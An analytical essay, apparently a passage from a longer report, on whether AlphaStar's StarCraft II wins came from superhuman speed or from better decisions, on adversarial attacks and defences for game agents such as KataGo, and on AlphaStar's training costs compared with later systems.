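Within days of the January 2019 broadcast, people were arguing more about AlphaStar's clicking than its strategies. DeepMind had reported that the agents averaged 277 actions per minute (APM), fewer than either Wünsch or Komincz, and took an average of 350 milliseconds to act on what they observed. From these figures and a test with the in-game camera, DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not through click rate, reaction speed or its view of the map.

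Judging by the fights, many players thought AlphaStar won by faster control. The game's counter sometimes showed it exceeding 1,000 actions per minute in combat, and its commands always landed exactly where it sent them, because it gave coordinates instead of moving a mouse. In one game against Komincz, it attacked from three sides at once with Stalkers, pulling damaged ones out of the fight, and beat an army of Immortals, a heavy unit that normally destroys Stalkers. Aleksi Pietikäinen made the best-known case against DeepMind in an online essay. According to Boing Boing's summary, he argued that AlphaStar played with superhuman speed and precision, that DeepMind claimed to have prevented this but had not, and that the company most likely knew.

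### What an average hides

An agent can average few actions per minute (APM) and still act extremely fast in a fight. Suppose an agent issues 97 actions in the first 55 seconds of a minute, while it builds and waits, and 83 in the last five, when the armies meet. Its average for the minute is 180 APM, but during the fight it acts at 83 × 12, or about 1,000 APM. A professional who keeps up a steady 270 APM fits only 22 or 23 actions into the same five seconds, about a quarter as many.

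The limits on the December agents allowed such bursts. Vinyals said after the broadcast that an agent could average at most 600 APM over five seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 seconds and 300 over a minute. He said his team had taken these values from human statistics. Six hundred APM over five seconds is 50 actions, and the rule allowed an agent to take all 50 in a single second.

The game's counter can also show more actions per minute (APM) than the limit allowed. DeepMind explained that October that one agent action may combine selecting a unit, choosing an ability and choosing a target, which the game counts as up to three actions. A reading above 1,000 APM therefore doesn't prove that DeepMind failed to enforce its limit. The limit itself was loose, however, and human statistics were a poor guide to setting it.

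### Empty clicks

Empty clicks also distort the comparison, because APM counts them like any other action. In the second game between Komincz and AlphaStar, Komincz's highest five-second rate was 615 APM and AlphaStar's was 495, according to Korzekwa, who analysed the replays for AI Impacts, a group that studies progress in AI. But Komincz reached his peak early in the game, by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either an order. Players may do this to warm up their fingers or to watch two things at once. AlphaStar reached its peak in the fight that probably won it the game, when most of its actions were precise orders to dodge, to concentrate fire on the most vulnerable enemies, or to lift enemy units off the ground so that they couldn't fight.

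Korzekwa also tried padding his own play with unnecessary actions in a game against the built-in AI. His average rose from 50 to 130 actions per minute (APM), and the game went about as well as one he had played normally that day. Other fast bursts are useful but easy to produce. Sotala once made 100 actions in ten seconds, a rate of 600 APM, but about a third came from holding down a key to turn larvae into soldiers.

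For a fairer comparison, Korzekwa separated five-second peaks in combat from other peaks. He used AlphaStar's five December games against Komincz and 15 tournament replays between professionals.

| Five-second peaks | APM |
|---|---|
| Professionals outside combat, typical | 550–600 |
| Professionals in combat, typical | 200–350 |
| Professionals in combat, highest he could confirm without padding | 400–450 |
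| Lowest combat peak of a professional who won | 215 |
| AlphaStar's lowest peak in a win over Komincz | just under 500 |

On six occasions, AlphaStar averaged over 500 actions per minute (APM) for more than five seconds of combat, without any empty clicks. Korzekwa concluded that it had probably won through speed, though he thought this was harder to prove than many critics believed. He is not an expert on the game, he judged by eye whether a player was mainly fighting, and his software sometimes placed events a few seconds off. But 500 APM is far enough above the usual human range that even a good deal of error wouldn't account for the difference.

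Asked afterwards about AlphaStar's play, Komincz said it won because of its mechanics. He said there had been few crucial decisions and that AlphaStar won whenever the armies were about the same size. But he had also praised its "advanced moves and different strategies" in DeepMind's announcement, so he didn't think it won by mechanics alone.

### The zoomed-out view

In the first ten games, the agents could see everything on the map outside the fog of war at once. DeepMind pointed out that they still switched their attention between places about 30 times a minute, much like the two professionals. But the agents could still see the rest of the map when they switched. A person who looks back at their base for a second can't see the fight during that second, while AlphaStar could control Stalkers on three sides of an army and still keep its factories working.

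DeepMind then trained two new agents for seven days, one with the zoomed-out view and one that had to move a camera. On the company's internal leaderboard the camera agent was almost as strong, with an estimated rating above 7,000. This is reasonable evidence that the view mattered little in games between agents. It is almost no evidence about the effect of clicking, because DeepMind didn't vary the agents' speed or accuracy.

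The camera agent lost its only game against Komincz. Korzekwa suspected that the camera and the short training were both to blame. The agent seemed less able to handle events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its army, which suggests trouble with the camera. But the agents that beat Wünsch had trained for about as long as the camera agent, and they had lost 94% of their practice games against the agents that later beat Komincz. A week less training could therefore explain a much weaker agent even if the camera had no effect.

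In a later test by Vinyals and colleagues, the camera more clearly reduced performance. Agents trained only by imitation beat the built-in Elite opponent in 96% of games without the camera and 87% with it. Reinforcement learning might have taught them to use the camera better, but the paper doesn't report the same comparison for fully trained agents.

### The limits for the ladder games

DeepMind tightened the conditions before AlphaStar played on the public ladder.

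| | December 2018 | Final version, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| View | Full detail of everything outside the fog | Full detail of enemies only inside a movable camera window |
| Actions in five seconds | At most 50 | At most 22, not counting duplicates |
| Actions in a minute | At most 300 | At most 264, as a result of the five-second limit |
| Delay | 350 ms on average | About 110 ms for processing and transmission, plus a wait that the agent chooses, 370 ms on average |

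If both limits count actions in the same way, the new one reduced the maximum number of actions in five seconds by 56%, but the maximum in a minute by only 12%. Reducing the five-second maximum more was the right choice, since the complaint was about bursts. Moving the camera also counts as an action, so looking around leaves fewer actions for everything else. The rule still allows an agent to take all 22 actions in one second and then do nothing for four.

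The delays are harder to compare with a person's. If every wait lasted exactly 370 ms, an event at a random moment would go unnoticed for 185 ms on average, and AlphaStar would respond about 295 ms after it happened. But an event just before the next observation would get a response in about 110 ms, which is faster than people can react to something they see. An event just after the agent had decided to wait two seconds would get a very late response. A fixed minimum delay would remove the very fast reactions but may not be enough. Canaan and colleagues describe how OpenAI's Dota 2 agents interrupted spells in ways that looked impossible for humans, even with a reaction time of 200 ms.

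AlphaStar could also select any set of its own units anywhere on the map, while people have to prepare groups and assign keys to them. Its grid of target points was equally coarse everywhere, so it could aim more accurately than a person outside the camera window but less accurately inside it. Vinyals and colleagues say AlphaStar didn't seem to exploit these abilities in practice.

AlphaStar's developers also acknowledge that there is no universally accepted definition of fairness for such matches, so they settled the limits with professional players and Blizzard employees. Wünsch approved the limits and wrote that AlphaStar's control was excellent but not "on a level that a human couldn't theoretically achieve", and that it no longer noticed everything when he attacked in several places. His opinion is valuable because he knew the game far better than most researchers and had played the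 December agents himself. But he was also on the team and co-wrote the paper. It is also possible that no human has reached that level of control, even if one theoretically could.

The paper's Battle.net measurements, which include the game's own count of effective actions, are better evidence. The table's peak is the rate that players exceeded only 0.1% of the time.

| Race | AlphaStar: average APM | of which effective | effective peak | Humans: average APM | of which effective | effective peak |
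|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 183 | 487 | 260 | 174 | 671 |
| Protoss | 205 | 187 | 503 | 234 | 165 | 739 |
| Zerg | 259 | 211 | 655 | 317 | 205 | 1,259 |

AlphaStar issued fewer total actions than people did but slightly more effective actions, and its peaks were much lower. The human peaks need some caution, however, because the highest effective rate for human Zerg players was 4,166 APM, or almost 70 actions a second. That must come from holding down a key, which the game evidently counts as effective actions. The table also doesn't show fights separately, and Korzekwa found the largest difference in fights. He looked less closely at ladder replays that players believed to be AlphaStar's, but the peaks he found there were no higher than 380 APM and did not occur in combat.

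According to Boing Boing, Pietikäinen thought the January bursts arose because the agents had copied useless clicking from human recordings and could not unlearn it. In his account, DeepMind had to raise the limit so that the agents could act at all, and they learned to use the extra speed in fights. But the final version also learned from human recordings, and about 91% of its Terran and Protoss actions were effective, compared with roughly 70% for people. Copying humans therefore doesn't always leave an agent clicking uselessly. A weaker version of his explanation could still be true, because the new limit ignored duplicate actions, so needless repeat clicks would not have counted against an agent.

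### Strength at other speeds

Vinyals and colleagues tested the effect of the action limit directly in their shortened training setup. The table lists each limit, converted to actions per minute, and how often each agent would beat the one with the normal limit, estimated with DeepMind's internal Elo formula.

| Limit | Actions per minute | Elo | Expected win rate against the normal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
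| 10% of normal | 26 | 1,145 | 27% |
| 25% | 66 | 1,419 | 42% |
| 50% | 132 | 1,536 | 50% |
| Normal | 264 | 1,540 | 50% |
| 200% | 528 | 1,411 | 42% |
| No limit | – | 1,392 | 41% |

Halving the limit made almost no difference. Even the agent with only 26 actions a minute was far stronger than the Elite opponent and than an agent that had only imitated people. With so few actions, it must have made better use of each one, which is the best evidence that AlphaStar learned to make good decisions and not just to click quickly.

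Letting the agents act faster made them weaker, which surprised the AlphaStar team. They tentatively suggested that an agent allowed many actions spends its training perfecting small fights and learns fewer strategies. If so, a longer training run might have reversed the result.

The test doesn't rule out that the December agents won by speed. It measured strength against other agents, which never miss a click or lose track of a unit and so could defend against fast attacks far better than Komincz could. All the agents in the test also kept their perfect accuracy, and an agent that always selects exactly the right Stalker may have control that no person can match, even at 132 actions a minute.

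The ladder results fit the view that the earlier conditions helped AlphaStar. DeepMind had estimated the rating of the agents that beat Komincz at nearly 7,000, and the final Protoss agent reached 6,275 under the tighter limits. But the earlier estimate didn't come from ladder games, and the final agent also had to play against all three races on several maps, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference came from the limits.

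### Speed as part of the game

Defenders of AlphaStar can reply that StarCraft II has always rewarded speed. Professionals practise for years to give orders faster and more precisely, and their wins are accepted even when speed decides them. By this standard, an agent that wins fights through better control has played better. Canaan and colleagues cite a related defence by a writer named Huang, who argued that since DeepMind wanted methods for complex problems outside games, it was good that the agent found a strategy that made the most of its own strengths.

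Speed alone had also never been enough to beat professionals. Brood War bots issued thousands of actions a minute for years and still lost. If AlphaStar had been no better than those bots at deciding what to build and when to attack, its bursts of fast actions would not have won it ten games in a row.

But competitions between people do limit how players control a game. Canaan and colleagues mention players disqualified from tournaments for using mice that carry out programmed sequences of actions. They also discuss the rules for soccer between robots and people, where Peter Stone and his colleagues wanted to preserve "the essence of the game". A robot that ran much faster than any human would win at something that only resembled soccer. What counts as fair control in StarCraft is partly a matter of taste, and the players who complained in January clearly thought AlphaStar's was unfair.

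Control also changes which decisions are good. Building mostly Stalkers against Immortals is a mistake for a person, but it may be correct for an agent that can rescue each Stalker just before it dies. AlphaStar's choice could therefore have been excellent even if Komincz would have been wrong to copy it. For this reason, we can't neatly divide the credit for a single game between decisions and control. But measuring how often an agent wins when it has to train and play with a person's control would be more informative than another count of clicks.

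### A match that could settle it

Such a match would need tighter conditions than those on the ladder:

- **Actions:** a limit based on what professionals do in fights, over one second as well as five. Korzekwa's lowest figure for a winner, 215 APM, would allow about 18 actions in five seconds, counted as his replay software counts them.
- **Accuracy:** random errors in where each click lands, with larger errors for quick movements over long distances, in line with measurements of professionals using a mouse.
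- **Reactions:** a minimum delay for every event, instead of an average.
- **View:** a camera that the agent must also use to select units and choose targets, unless it has prepared a group in advance as a person would.

The agent wouldn't need to play from the screen image. Canaan and colleagues argue that people don't picture expert play as recognising pixel patterns, and an agent that used pixels could still judge distances more exactly than a person.

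One fixed agent would then play a long series against professionals using their usual race. The same professionals would also play an agent trained in the same way but with the December limits. If both agents won about equally often, better decisions would probably explain the December wins. If the more restricted agent did much worse, those wins probably depended heavily on control. With 100 games under each set of limits, a fall in win rate from 70% to 50% would usually be distinguishable from chance. Vinyals and colleagues compared different action limits only in games between agents.

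Some people would still dispute the chosen limits. A simpler test would run the game at half speed while allowing the agent no more actions per game than before. Professionals would have twice as long to carry out each order, so if the agent kept winning, it would be hard to attribute its wins to speed alone. The professionals would need some weeks of practice first, because they learned their timing at full speed.

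## Whether trained agents withstand unfamiliar opponents

An agent that wins through good decisions may have learned to make them only against the opponents it met in training. Its rating wouldn't show this, because it averages results against many opponents.

Suppose that out of 100 rock-paper-scissors players, 80 always play scissors, 15 always play rock and 5 always play paper. A newcomer who always plays rock beats 80 of them, draws with 15 and loses to 5. If a draw counts as half a win, the newcomer scores 87.5%, the best possible score against this group. A newcomer who chooses at random scores only 50% on average. But an opponent who notices that the first newcomer always plays rock can win every game by playing paper, while no opponent can expect to score more than 50% against the second.

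Exploitability puts a number on this difference. In a game that gives both sides equal chances, it is

exploitability = best possible opponent's score − 50%,

which is 50 points for the rock player and 0 for the random one. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a game as large as Go, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, and StarCraft II is no easier. But researchers can look for an opponent that wins. If they find one that scores 97%, the exploitability is at least 47 points. If they find none, either the agent is hard to exploit or the search wasn't good enough.

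### The transport that AlphaStar kept chasing

In the live game of January 2019, Komincz loaded Immortals into a Warp Prism, a flying Protoss transport, and dropped them in AlphaStar's base. When AlphaStar brought its army back, he picked the Immortals up and flew away, and when the army left, he returned. He used these few units to keep a much larger force moving back and forth while he built the army that won him the game.

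A good human player might fall for this once or twice, then leave some Stalkers at home or build a Phoenix, a Protoss fighter that can shoot down transports. AlphaStar kept responding the same way. Bringing the army home works well against an opponent who has committed to an attack, but not against one who plans to leave before the army arrives. Reinforcement learning changes a habit like this only if the habit makes the agent lose games in training, and AlphaStar's network did not change during a match. The most likely explanation is that its training opponents rarely or never used repeated drops.

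That is still a guess, because this agent had trained for only a week and had to use a camera. It might have learned to leave a few defenders behind if it had trained for longer against the same opponents.

### Losses on the public ladder

Huang, Wu and colleagues at Tencent looked at the ladder games that DeepMind released. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, they report that Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, and that AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively. Poor scouting makes a cannon rush harder to stop, because the defender usually needs to find the cannons near their base early.

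Vinyals and colleagues tested agents against strategies they had kept out of the league, including a cannon rush, but they recorded only which side won more than 80 of 160 games. An agent could therefore pass the cannon rush test while losing 45% of its games.

The ladder losses call for some caution. The released games include those of the imitation and midpoint agents, so some of the losses may not be the final agents'. Huang and colleagues were also presenting a method meant to improve on AlphaStar's.

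Because AlphaStar played anonymously on the ladder, its games were a good test of how it did against people playing normally, but a poor way to find rare weaknesses. Suppose one ladder player in a hundred uses a strategy that always beats AlphaStar. The chance of meeting none of these players is about 74% in 30 games (0.99^30) and 40% in all 90 games of the final test. Meeting one would add a single loss among many, and without a rematch nobody would learn whether the same strategy would work again.

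### A Go program that loses to bad players

The best evidence of what a deliberate search for an agent's weaknesses can find comes from Go. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play and searches ahead before each move. This look-ahead is usually measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines. With a few thousand visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than any human.

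Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves and could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as it improved.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. After the team added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

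So the researchers trained another adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
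| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helped, but at 10 million visits a single move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware.

Wang and colleagues' adversary beats the Go program KataGo, which beats professionals, but it plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. Those losses are how they tell an exploit from ordinary strength, since a program that was simply better than KataGo would beat the amateurs too.

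People can also use the trick. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had practised with it, apparently without finding this flaw. Several years of ordinary play are therefore weak evidence that an agent has no such flaw.

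KataGo was far better than any human and still had such weaknesses, so they do not necessarily disappear as agents improve. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) had described similar attacks in simulated robot games, where the adversary won by confusing its opponent, but those robots were not especially good players, which left open whether better agents would have the same problem.

### Three attempts to repair it

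From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo using only 32 visits. But after the adversary trained further against the repaired KataGo, it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two of their own. For the first, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. For the second, they built a Go program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. KataGo's developer had suspected that the convolutional network judged groups of stones too locally to recognise a large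 ring.

| Defence | Attack | Win rate | Defender's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, late 2023 | "Gift" trick | 91% | 512 |
| Practice positions, late 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds | Ring, new adversary | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last adversary of the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

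In the gift trick, which was new, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not take one back because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. Nearly all the other reliable attacks were variations on the ring. Humans see little difference between these variations and find them all about equally easy to defend against. KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular rings but not the general pattern.

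The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo beat every earlier adversary in the series. The new adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, though training it took less than 5% of the compute used to train the defender. Training the last adversary in the series took 26%, and it still often won against a much deeper search.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack takes little compute, but stopping an attacker who can adapt is much harder. They suggest that training against enough different attacks might eventually work, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, so a search that needs less compute would help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), which still cites the original 97% result, describes one called MADRID, which doesn't have to train an adversary to find situations in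 which agents fail.

### What this says about StarCraft

The KataGo results show that an agent can play far above human level on average and still have a weakness that a beginner could avoid. There is no obvious reason StarCraft should be an exception. In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an adversary against a fixed StarCraft II agent and claimed the first practical attack of this kind on such a complex video game.

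Their method trains the adversary to maximise the difference between its own reward and its victim's. Earlier attacks maximised only the adversary's reward, which is enough when one player's gain is the other's loss. But StarCraft agents often also receive rewards for things such as collecting resources, so an adversary could earn a high reward without hurting its opponent.

AlphaStar has a better defence against unfamiliar opponents than KataGo had when Wang and colleagues first attacked it. KataGo trained mainly against itself, while AlphaStar's league included exploiters, which are agents trained only to find weaknesses in other agents. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in a population like this may produce more robust agents than plain self-play, but they didn't test it.

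However, AlphaStar's exploiters had little time for each attempt. A main exploiter restarted after at most 4 billion steps, about 2% of the roughly 190 billion steps that a main agent trained for in 44 days at 50,000 steps a second. By comparison, the first successful ring attack used 14% of KataGo's training compute. The comparison is rough because the exploiters started from a network that could already imitate people, while the original Go adversary started from scratch. Still, an outsider attacking one frozen AlphaStar agent could search for far longer than any exploiter did in one attempt.

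Wang and colleagues found KataGo's weaknesses by consulting its network and playing it thousands of times. Outsiders couldn't do the same with AlphaStar, because DeepMind published its replays, pseudocode and network design, but not the trained networks. AlphaStar also chooses its actions partly at random, which makes an exploit that needs a long, precise sequence of moves harder to repeat, although the fog of war makes such an exploit easier to hide. Unlike KataGo, AlphaStar was never far above the best humans, so a strong professional could beat it without any exploit.

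### Training better exploiters

A smaller league may be worse at finding weaknesses. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a copy with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. Its agents kept improving, but the variety of strategies in the league remained "significantly limited".

Huang and colleagues found a related problem when they rebuilt AlphaStar's league for Protoss. The exploiters gradually stopped beating the main agent. DeepMind had seen the same decline and took it as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust. Huang and colleagues think the exploiters were getting worse at finding weaknesses, because an exploiter that searches freely among all strategies is unlikely to find one that beats a strong agent. The exploiters' failure to find a winning strategy doesn't by itself show that none exists.

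The ROA-Star system gives many of its exploiters a specific human build order to practise, using the same kind of strategy summary, z, that AlphaStar used. Some exploiters start as copies of the current main agent and practise one of its most successful build orders. These exploiters concentrate on unit control and look for small mistakes in fights.

Other exploiters start from the imitation network and practise build orders that the main agent carries out badly. Rewarding them for similarity to the build order worked poorly because an agent could collect most of the reward by making the common soldiers and leaving out the crucial building. ROA-Star instead rewards each correct item until the first mistake, and also trains the agent directly to make the item it missed. If the plan is Pylon, Gateway, Forge, Cannon and the agent skips the Forge, it earns rewards only for the Pylon and Gateway.

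ROA-Star also tries to fix the poor scouting. A separate network, trained on human games, predicts what the opponent is hiding. Every 30 seconds, the agent receives a reward if the network's predictions have improved. Suppose the opponent has secretly built a Dark Shrine, which lets it produce invisible fighters, and the network gives this a probability of 20%. The error is −ln(0.2), or 1.61. If a scout then finds evidence that raises the probability to 90%, the error falls to 0.11 and the agent receives a reward of 1.50. The agent is not penalized if the error grows, because predictions get harder late in the game anyway.

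After five days of training, Huang and colleagues compared agents with and without this opponent model, both otherwise trained by AlphaStar's method.

| Opponent's strategy | Without opponent model | With opponent model |
|---|---|---|
| Void Rays (heavy aircraft) | 54% | 60% |
| Dark Shrine built away from the main base | 50% | 56% |
| Stalkers with teleportation | 22% | 52% |
| Disruptors | 48% | 58% |

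The largest gain was against the teleporting Stalkers. The agent with the model more often responded to them by building a Robotics Facility, where Protoss players make Immortals.

The team then trained ROA-Star and its copy of AlphaStar for ten days each and tested both main agents against every agent from the two leagues. The AlphaStar copy won 70.2% of its games on average, but only 1% against its worst opponent. ROA-Star won 84.1% on average and 44% against its worst opponent. The copy's 1% looks like the rock player's problem, but its worst opponent may have been a much stronger all-round agent from the other league. The result would show an exploit only if that opponent lost to agents that the copy could beat. The copy also had far less training than the original AlphaStar.

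In a better test, three professionals, ranked 19th, 25th and 39th among Protoss players, each played 20 games against the same ROA-Star agent, which had trained for 50 days. Huang and colleagues encouraged them to look for weaknesses. The agent won 32 of the 60 games, with scores of 10–10, 12–8 and 10–10. These results don't support the paper's description of the agent as superhuman.

ROA-Star was ahead of all three professionals early on, and its win rate fell as they learned. Huang and colleagues take its final win rates of at least 50% as a sign that no player found a strategy that could keep beating it. But those rates include the early games, so the order of wins and losses matters more than the total. An agent that leads 4–1 and finishes at 10–10 has lost nine of its last fifteen games. The professionals were still improving when the test ended, so 20 games each were too few to show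 where the agent's win rate would have settled.

### New maps and new versions

An agent may also face a familiar opponent on an unfamiliar map. Maps differ in the distance between the bases, the width of the paths and the places where a transport can approach unseen. A network trained on a few maps may learn when and by which path attacks usually arrive, without learning to work this out from the terrain.

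There is very little evidence on this question. AlphaStar learned from human games on versions 4.8.2 to 4.8.6 and played the ladder on 4.9.3, so it coped with some difference between versions, but DeepMind avoided the new ladder maps. Huang and colleagues trained ROA-Star by reinforcement learning on one map, Kairos Junction, and the professionals played against it on that same map.

A larger change, such as the 2026 cut in the number of starting workers, would be a harder test. Every build order would run late, and an agent that had memorised when to expect a rush could get the timing of every rush wrong. Human players have to adjust too, but they can read the patch notes before their first game. A fair comparison would test a frozen agent and a group of professionals on the same unfamiliar map and measure how much each side's results fell over the first few games and how much training the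 agent then needed to recover.

### How to find out

A proper test of robustness would have experts try to beat a single frozen agent for pay. They could play it as often as they liked over several weeks, share what they found and study the replays. A bonus for each strategy that works repeatedly would encourage them to try unusual ones.

The organisers should report results in blocks of 20 games, because a total doesn't show whether results changed as players learned. A player who claims to have found a winning strategy should use it in 20 new games. If the strategy won all 20, the 95% lower confidence bound on its win rate would be 86%.

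Some of the players should be much weaker than the agent, because if Komincz beats AlphaStar, he may just have played better. By Blizzard's formula, a player rated 5,000 should win only about 1% of games against AlphaStar's final Protoss agent. If such a player learned a trick and then won half of them, the trick would almost certainly be the reason. A trained adversary should also attack the same agent, since it may find tactics that no person would think to try.

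If the developers then repaired the agent, they would have to repeat the test with new attackers. The old strategies would probably fail, as they did against KataGo, but that would be very little evidence that a new one would also fail.

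## What the skill cost and whether it carries over

AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level only after an enormous amount of practice. A person who moves from StarCraft to another strategy game keeps some of their skill, so it matters whether AlphaStar's practice was useful beyond StarCraft II.

### What AlphaStar's training took

Each of the league's twelve agents trained for 44 days on 32 third-generation tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's processors for neural networks. According to Vinyals and colleagues, half of these TPUs computed the agent's actions in 16,000 simultaneous games and the other half updated its network. The games ran on about 4,200 ordinary processor cores per agent. The whole league used 384 TPUs and some 50,000 cores to play 192,000 games at a time, for a total of about 400,000 TPU-hours. This total excludes the experiments that led up to the final run.

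The usual figure for AlphaStar's practice, 200 years of play per agent, comes from the preliminary version, whose league ran for only 14 days. *SCC* (Wang, Song et al., 2020) repeats it. The final version's training speed allows a rough estimate of its practice. Each learner processed 50,000 steps a second and used every record twice, so it received about 25,000 new steps a second, or 95 billion in 44 days. With an average wait of 370 milliseconds between steps, that is roughly 1,100 years of play. The true figure could easily be half or double that, because the average wait may have been different in training and the learners may not always have run at full speed.

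A professional who plays ten hours a day, 300 days a year, for ten years accumulates 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years of nonstop play. On these assumptions, an AlphaStar agent practised about 300 times as much, or 60 times as much by the older figure. It also started from 971,000 recorded games, or about 20 years of play at 11 minutes a game.

However, DeepMind had to do the training only once. A finished agent runs on one high-end consumer graphics processor, and DeepMind could copy it as often as it liked, while every new professional has to learn the game from the beginning. If 400,000 TPU-hours are spread over a million copies, each copy accounts for 24 minutes. The amount of training may hardly matter to someone who just wants a strong opponent, but it matters much more to someone judging how well the agent learns.

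### Comparable results for less

Later teams got strong results with much less training. SCC (StarCraft Commander), from the Beijing company inspir.ai, used AlphaStar's basic plan of imitation and then league training. The table compares it with AlphaStar and Tencent's ROA-Star. The last row is training speed multiplied by training time, using SCC's longest-trained main agent.

| | AlphaStar | SCC | ROA-Star |
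|---|---|---|---|
| League games | All three races, several maps | Terran against Terran, one map | Protoss against Protoss, one map |
| Simultaneous games per agent | 16,000 | 1,000 | 2,400 |
| Steps processed per second | 50,000 | 800 | 11,000 |
| Days of training | 44 | 58 | 50 |
| Total steps per agent | 190 billion | 4 billion | 48 billion |

Wang, Song and colleagues estimate that each SCC agent practised for 30 years of play. In June 2020, SCC beat two professionals, TIME and TooDming, 2–0 each. Four straight wins give a 95% lower bound of only 47% on its average win rate, so they don't show that SCC was the better player. SCC also averaged about 400 actions per minute, compared with 200 for AlphaStar's Terran agent on the ladder. Its peaks came close to 1,000, similar to the bursts that players had complained about in AlphaStar's first matches.

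Some of the savings came from better engineering. SCC used a coarser map, 64 by 64 instead of 128 by 128, which nearly halved the size of each training record and barely affected imitation. The team also trained some exploiters faster by starting them as copies of the main agent and rewarding them for following a particular human strategy, a method ROA-Star later used. These exploiters learned to rush with Reapers, fast Terran infantry, which they had struggled to do well when rewarded only for winning. The main agent then learned to stop the rush.

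The narrower task probably saved more, since each AlphaStar agent had to handle three races on several maps, while SCC's league covered one pairing on one map. Neither SCC nor ROA-Star repeated AlphaStar's full result with all three races on the public ladder, so they don't show how few resources that would take.

Huang and colleagues claim that ROA-Star used "orders of magnitude less resources" than AlphaStar, but their own comparison doesn't support this. ROA-Star played about a seventh as many games at once and processed steps at about a fifth of the speed. For each agent, it used 64 GPUs where AlphaStar used 256 TPU cores, and it used slightly more CPU cores. Its results against people were good for the computing resources it used. Besides the 60 games against three other professionals, it won three of five against herO, who ranked second in the world among Protoss players.

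There is less evidence about DI-star, an agent from the Chinese company SenseTime. The company says it reached parity with top professionals in multiple games. Zhou Hang, an eight-time Chinese StarCraft II champion who works there, said training took five weeks. That is not much shorter than AlphaStar's 44 days, and we can't tell how much computation it took without knowing the number of processors. SenseTime also has an obvious interest in these claims being believed, but it released DI-star as open source, which makes it easier to test independently than AlphaStar.

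### Learning only from recorded games

Mathieu and colleagues at DeepMind removed the most resource-intensive part of training, playing the games. Their agents learned from 1.4 million recorded ladder games, which total over 30 years of play, and played only to have their strength measured. This approach, called offline reinforcement learning, is also attractive outside games, where letting an agent learn by making mistakes is often too risky.

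An offline agent can't test its estimates by playing. Suppose none of the recorded players attacked with all their workers in a certain position, and the network wrongly estimates that this would win. An agent that plays games would try the attack, lose and correct the estimate, but an offline agent may come to prefer the attack and never correct the estimate. Several standard algorithms did badly for this kind of reason. One of them, deep Q-learning, estimates a value for each action, and its agents never beat the built-in Elite opponent.

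Like AlphaStar, two of the three best agents started from imitation and then used actor–critic learning, but their value function had to stay based on the outcomes of the human games. When the team updated it to follow the agent's changing play, the win rate rose at first and then fell.

One AlphaStar imitation agent lost 90% of its games to the best offline agents. It played all three races with a single network, and DeepMind's other imitation agents were much stronger. The ratings below are calculated with the formula used in chess, with the Elite opponent set at 1,000.

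| Agent | Elo |
|---|---|
| Built-in Elite | 1,000 |
| AlphaStar imitation, one network for all races | 1,171 |
| AlphaStar imitation, one network per race | 1,280 |
| The same, with extra training on strong players' wins | 1,545 |
| Best offline agent, one network for all races | 1,578 |
| Final AlphaStar | 2,968 |

The best offline agent was rated only 33 Elo points above the strongest imitation agent from 2019, which corresponds to winning about 55% of games. This somewhat understates the progress, because the offline agent played all three races with one network, which is harder. But the final AlphaStar was rated 1,390 points above the offline agent, which would be expected to win about one game in 3,000 against it. AlphaStar's league had processed over 200 times as many steps as the offline agent, and it also needed computation to run the games.

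Reaching the level of a good amateur seems to take much less training. Mathieu and colleagues got almost the same performance from a tenth of their recordings. SCC's imitation agent peaked at a win rate of just over 70% against Elite whether it learned from 4,638 games or 105,034, although the larger set helped once the team processed more games per update. A few thousand recordings can produce a fairly competent player, but all the agents in this report that competed with professionals also needed decades or centuries of play.

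### Chollet's measure

François Chollet, whose complaint about data-hungry systems Marcus quoted, made his full argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, published within a week of the AlphaStar paper in 2019. He argues that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge of the task or supplying more training data, even if the system becomes no better at learning. In the extreme case, a program that listed the correct move for every position would play perfectly without having learned anything.

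His formula for the efficiency of learning, in simplified form, is

intelligence = difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience),

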